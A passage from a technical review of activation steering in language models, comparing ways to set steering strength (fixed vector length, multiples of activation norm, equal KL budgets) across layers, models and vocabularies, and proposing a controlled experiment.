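The same problem can distort a comparison of methods. One experiment on Qwen3-14B compared several ways of building vectors for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. It tested every vector at scales from −25 to 25, but the mean-difference vector was added at layer 22 and the others were added at layer 7. The layer 7 vectors shifted more answers, and at large scales they often prevented the model from giving a clear answer, which the mean-difference vector never did. Both results could arise simply because the same scale is a larger relative push at layer 7, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the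 method from the effect of the layer.

### The case for a fixed multiple

Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each layer, dividing it by the typical size of its coordinates. Adding a steering vector of length 10 to an activation of length 100 therefore changes the next layer's input by roughly the same proportion as adding one of length 1 to an activation of length 10. This is the main argument for relative-norm scaling, which sets the strength as a multiple of activation length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applies this scaling to models of different sizes, because activations are also longer in larger models.

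In the survey of Qwen3-8B, scaling each vector to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream made the text more consistently coherent across layers. Adding a vector of that size at right angles to the activation turns the activation by about 19 degrees at any depth.

A 2026 experiment tested the rule on four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The strength at each layer was the average activation length there, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates and multiplied by a common multiplier. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a multiplier of 1 gives a push of 1/64 of the activation's length. The vector was added at every layer between 40 and 90 per cent of the depth, so in a 32-layer model the pushes could add up to about a quarter of the activation's length.

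The experiment steered the models towards refusing harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. Without steering, the safety scores were 98.9 per cent for Gemma, 89.6 for Qwen, 88.6 for Llama and 62.7 for Mistral. Positive steering raised all four scores, with Gemma reaching 100 per cent and Qwen 97.3 per cent at a multiplier of 1. Every model broke down at a multiplier of 3.

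This agreement is notable because activation lengths differ so much between families, but the models may still have different limits. Gemma and Qwen worked well at 1 and broke down at 3, so their limits could lie anywhere in between. If one limit were near 1 and the other near 3, they would differ about threefold in strength and, by the small-step formula, about ninefold in KL. The experiment also covered only one behaviour and did not measure KL.

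### What angle and length contribute

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies the two changes separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

The information about these concepts lies in the direction of an activation. Linear classifiers trained to detect each concept from direction alone did almost as well as those trained on the whole activation, while those trained on length alone did little better than chance.

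They then rotated activations to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector and multiplied their length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. Length had little effect on the behaviour but a large effect on fluency. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, multiplying by 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text in every test split. Modest lengthening reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, or about 0.59 nats of cross-entropy per token.

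Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation at fixed length leaves too little room for other information. This is consistent with the geometry. If an activation starts at right angles to the steering vector, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks its component perpendicular to that vector to 71 per cent of its original length. Making the activation 20 per cent longer raises that figure to 86 per cent.

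These results support scaling by activation length in one respect, since the final angle depends on the ratio of the push's length to the activation's. But the same ratio can produce different final angles, because the starting angle also matters. A push of half the activation's length gives a final cosine of 0.45 if the activation started at right angles to the vector, 0.64 if it started at a cosine of 0.3, and 0.21 if it started at −0.3. Side effects can also differ at the same final angle, as the differences in perplexity show.

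The choice between an average activation length and each token's own length matters more in some models than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths varied relatively little between examples in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more in most layers of Gemma. Using a single average will therefore change some Gemma tokens' activations by a much larger proportion than others.

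### Gemma at a tenth of the multiple

The clearest evidence against a universal multiple comes from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, although its authors designed it to answer another question. They wanted to know whether the direction that best detects a concept (a probe) is also the best one for steering. They tested a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference between two classes of text, such as true and false answers, and Σ is a matrix that describes how widely activations spread within each class. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for this spread, and a very large λ gives the ordinary mean difference. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class.

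The study compared 14 of these directions at equal KL on neutral sentences. Detection worked best near λ = τ in all three models, while steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. At the same KL, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness.

The study had to make all its steering strengths ten times smaller for Gemma, even though they were already set as multiples of activation length. It attributes this to Gemma's far longer activations, but scaling by activation length is supposed to remove that difference. At the multiple of 0.1 used for Llama and Qwen, Gemma's KL would have been about 100 times larger than at the reduced strength.

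One likely reason is that much of the length of Gemma's activations is the same for every text. In the study, τ is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. The typical distance between an activation and its class average is the square root of the product of τ and the number of coordinates (4,096 in Llama and 3,840 in Gemma). This distance is about 6.4 in Llama, or 64 per cent of the activation's length, and 3,900 to 5,200 in Gemma, or only 10 to 13 per cent. A push of a tenth of the activation's length is therefore about a sixth of this distance in Llama, but between three quarters and all of it in Gemma.

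By the small-step formula, this difference would make Gemma's KL roughly 25 to 40 times larger. This rough estimate does not explain the whole hundredfold gap, but it suggests that the spread of activations may be a better unit than their length.

Much of Gemma's steering vector also seems to be inactive. Its mean difference was barely better than chance at detecting truthfulness or sentiment, and the study concludes that most of the vector's length lies along directions that do not carry the concept. The study also predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the component along the mean difference matters. For Gemma's truthfulness direction at λ = 100τ, the prediction was 58 per cent of the mean difference's effect, but the measured figure was 103 per cent, so removing most of the inactive part did not reduce the effect.

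*Disentangling Steering Vectors* also scales by activation length and defines its weak, intermediate and strong coefficients separately for each combination of model and layer.

### Budgets that differ between models

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* derives its KL budget from the mean-difference vector, so each combination of model and concept has its own budget, which all 14 of its directions share. The table gives each budget and the effect of the mean-difference vector. The last column estimates that effect at a common budget of 0.0020 nats, assuming the effect grows with the square root of KL.

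| Concept | Model | Budget (nats) | Effect at that budget | Estimated effect at 0.0020 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.0020 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.0020 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.0016 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.0024 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.0028 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The truthfulness effect is the change in the log-probability margin between the true answer and the most probable false one. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

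The paper says that Qwen and Gemma moved the truthfulness margin about twice as much as Llama "at the same side effect". The budgets are close but not equal, and correcting for the difference reduces Qwen's advantage from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.5. The results are much better evidence for comparing directions within one model than for judging which model is easier to steer.

The conclusions about directions hold when the saved curves are reread at 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4 times each budget, a 16-fold range of KL but only about a fourfold range of strength. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond. This check was not planned in advance and has no confidence intervals.

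One study avoided the problem of unequal budgets by comparing vectors within a single model, which requires no common dose across models. It used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, to transfer the mean difference from one model to another. It then compared the transferred vector with the receiving model's own vector, using that model's budget for both. Transferred vectors kept between 44 per cent (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) and 93 per cent (sentiment from Llama to Qwen) of the effect. Some of the loss may come from the map, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

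### The sweep across layers

The study repeated the comparison at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of each model, to test whether its main result depended on the layer. It used six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model (three) and concept (two), the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, though the two ranges overlapped in four. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

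This strongly supports the result within each layer, but the budgets differ again between layers. For truthfulness in Llama, the same multiple of 0.1 produced a KL of 0.0004 nats at layer 4, 0.0013 at layer 14 and 0.0062 at layer 28, a 15-fold range. Some of that range may come from the vectors, since each layer has its own mean difference.

Unequal budgets can change which layer looks best. In Llama, the sentiment effect was 0.85 at layer 14 and 1.14 at layer 28. The study does not list the sentiment budget at layer 28. If it grew between the two layers by the same factor as the truthfulness budget, steering layer 28 with layer 14's budget would produce an effect of about 0.52, which is smaller than layer 14's. For truthfulness, layer 14 already had the larger effect, 0.333 against 0.011, despite its smaller budget, so equalizing the budgets would widen the gap.

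*Look Before You Steer* found that its coefficients could be too strong or too weak in layers near the output. The study sets each coefficient as a multiple of activation length. At 92 per cent of the depth of the 2-billion-parameter model, the usual coefficients were too strong and coherence collapsed. At 86 per cent of the depth of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed coefficients above the tested range.

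### Equal KL and unequal confidence

Giving every layer and model the same KL budget would remove these differences in measured KL, but it might not make the comparison fair. A confident prediction needs a larger change in logits to reach the same KL, so a model that is more confident on the calibration text would be steered more strongly.

Calibrating two models to the same KL can make one look far easier to steer only because it was more certain about the neutral text. For example, one unit of the vector might shift a chosen logit by one in both models, while on neutral Wikipedia text the first gives the relevant token a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.99. Calibration to 0.01 nats would set their strengths at about 0.28 and 1.4. On a task prompt where both models are evenly divided between two answers, steering would raise the probability of the chosen answer to 57 per cent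 in the first model and about 80 per cent in the second. The second model's KL on that prompt would be about 0.23 nats, against 0.01 for the first.

Real text mixes certain and uncertain positions, which reduces the gap. Suppose the probability is 0.5 at half of the first model's positions and a tenth of the second model's, and 0.99 at the rest. The strengths are then 0.39 and 0.77, which still differ by about a factor of two. Larger models usually predict ordinary text with more confidence, so using the same KL budget for every model could make larger models seem more steerable than smaller ones across a whole study.

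The same KL on neutral text can disturb a task by different amounts in different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered Qwen and Gemma towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions, with the same budget of 0.0018 nats on neutral sentences. Among wrong answers that the model did not repeat consistently, a random direction increased refusals to answer by 9 percentage points in Qwen but by only 1 in Gemma. A single random direction may not be typical, and many things besides confidence differ between these models.

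Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is to change behaviour as much as possible for a given amount of disturbance to ordinary text, there is good reason to steer a confident model harder, because steering changes its predictions on that text less. That reason doesn't apply when measuring how strongly a model responds to a concept, since the model's confidence on unrelated text then affects the result. It helps in that case to calibrate on positions where the models are about equally confident and to report their average confidence alongside the KL.

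### Early and late layers

Steering at different layers can also produce equal next-token KL through different kinds of change. When a vector is added at an early layer, many later layers can process it and combine it with the context. A vector added near the output can do little except raise some tokens' scores and lower others'.

This may explain why the two concepts in the layer sweep behaved differently. The sentiment score uses eight positive and eight negative words at the next token, and a vector added in a late layer can promote such words directly. In Llama and Qwen, the effect on this score stayed high or kept rising towards the output. The truthfulness score compares whole answers, whose correct wording changes with every question. The effect on that score peaked at mid-depth and was close to zero in the late layers of Llama and Gemma. Ranking layers by the sentiment score would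 therefore favour late layers, even at equal KL.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors to reproduce a model's gains from reinforcement learning. A single vector at a low or middle layer recovered most of the gain, but vectors near the output recovered less. These late vectors shifted the average activation at the following layer more, so their weaker results were not due to a smaller shift. Raising the KL budget of a late vector may not help if its layer is the wrong place to produce the behaviour.

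Researchers can map how KL varies with depth without first choosing a concept. For each pair of layers, the survey of Qwen3-8B found the 12 directions at the earlier layer that produced the largest response at the later one. These are the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian between the two layers, and finding them took about 15 passes through the model per pair. The survey then added each vector at the earlier layer, measured the resulting KL, and recorded the largest of the 12 values for each pair. The complete map for one prompt took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs.

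Vectors added in the middle of the model produced the most consistently large KL, and those added in the final third produced less. Some vectors at very early layers caused high KL and incoherent text even after scaling by activation length. In Llama, by contrast, KL rose with depth, but the two sets of vectors are different in kind. The survey's vectors were the ones that later layers respond to most, and the effect of an early vector has more layers in which to grow. The KL produced by a given multiple therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its depth, so no single correction for each layer can be right for every vector.

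The maps are useful for finding layers to investigate, but a high KL did not always indicate an interesting change. Sometimes the only result was different formatting, or one odd token followed by almost the same text as the unsteered output. The direction that most affected the later layer was not always the one that most affected the output. The survey also tested only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed effects in the opposite direction.

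Comparing models at the same relative depth can introduce another bias, because their best layers may be at different depths. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used the same relative depth for Llama, Qwen and Gemma in its main comparison of truthfulness steering. That depth happened to be best for Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama it corresponded to layer 14, while steering worked best at layer 10. At layer 10, Llama's effect was 0.46 instead of 0.33, much closer to Qwen's 0.60.

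*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer and coefficient also vary from concept to concept. Some concepts worked over a wide range of settings and others only within a narrow one, so using the same default setting for every concept can make a good vector look useless. The paper used an automatic search, with 50 trials per concept, to choose among all layers and nine coefficients. When the search was limited to the 15 layers where the contrast pairs agreed best on a direction, it needed 39.8 per cent fewer trials, on average across three model families, to reach 95 per cent of the best score found. A fair comparison of models should allow the same number of trials for each, because a longer search tends to find a better result.

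### Vocabularies of different sizes

A model's vocabulary size has little direct effect on KL, since thousands of extra tokens with almost no probability add almost nothing to the sum. How the vocabulary divides text into tokens matters more.

Suppose steering changes the probability that a model names Milan from 0.6 to 0.3, and Madrid from 0.3 to 0.6. If each city is a single token, the KL divergence at the next token is 0.21 nats. If another model splits both names into "M" and the rest of the word, the KL at the next token is zero, because "M" has a probability of 0.9 with and without steering. The 0.21 nats appears one token later. A KL limit on the next token alone would therefore allow much stronger steering in the second model.

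Per-token averages are also hard to compare between models with different vocabularies, because the models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a passage has a total KL of 50 nats if one model divides it into 1,000 tokens, and 65 nats if another divides it into 1,300. It is better to sum KL over the same complete words or passages and divide by the number of characters.

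### Comparing whole curves

A single KL budget tests each vector at only one strength. An alternative is to test each vector at many strengths and plot the target effect against KL on neutral text. With the square root of KL on the horizontal axis, the small-step formula predicts a straight line near zero, and its slope measures how much effect the vector gives for a small disturbance. The rest of the curve shows where the effect levels off or reverses.

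The KL budget affects which of two layers ranks higher only if their curves of effect against KL cross. Suppose a vector's effect at one layer is 6 times the square root of KL, in nats, until it levels off at 1.5, while at another layer it is 4 times the square root until it reaches 3. At 0.01 nats, the effect is 0.6 at the first layer and 0.4 at the second. At 0.25 nats, it is 1.5 at the first and 2.0 at the second. The curves cross at about 0.14 nats, so a study that used a single budget could find either layer better.

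Curves also avoid arbitrary thresholds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* counts how many concepts pass a set of steering tests, but found that the count depended on the strengths tried. It uses the average size of the effect as its main measure instead.

The plot must also show the effect on a scale that is comparable across models. An increase of 2 in log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent to only 99.9 per cent. One option is to express the effect as a share of the change that an explicit instruction produces in the same model. Plotting the effect against KL on task prompts as well as on neutral text also helps, because a model that leads only on the neutral-text plot may have been steered more strongly on the task. The curves should stop where the text becomes incoherent, since a higher score beyond that point has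 no practical value.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

None of the studies discussed here applies fixed length, fixed multiple and fixed KL to the same vectors across several layers and models. An experiment that did so would need to hold the following constant:

- the contrast pairs, the method of building each vector and the token positions at which it enters;
- the neutral texts and task prompts, with KL measured over the same words in every model;
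- the layers tested, at several relative depths, and the number of trials allowed in any search for a best layer;
- the random directions used for comparison, with the same number at each layer of each model.

Each rule would then have one setting for all layers and models, such as a length of 10, a multiple of 0.1 or a KL of 0.01 nats. To compare the rules, the researcher could choose settings that give each rule the same average damage, such as a loss of 2 percentage points on a capability test. The fairest rule would be the one whose damage varies least around that average. If fixed KL led to losses of 1 to 3 points across models and fixed multiples led to losses of 0 to 15, fixed KL would be the fairer way to set steering strength.

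The measure of damage must not be another function of the same next-token probabilities, or KL would have a built-in advantage. Factual errors in written answers or failures on multi-step tasks would be suitable. The same data could also test the effect of confidence. For logit shifts unrelated to the tokens' probabilities, KL is roughly proportional to 1 − Σ pᵢ², so dividing by this quantity removes most of confidence's effect. If matching the corrected KL made the damage more even than matching ordinary KL, researchers should use the corrected KL to compare models.
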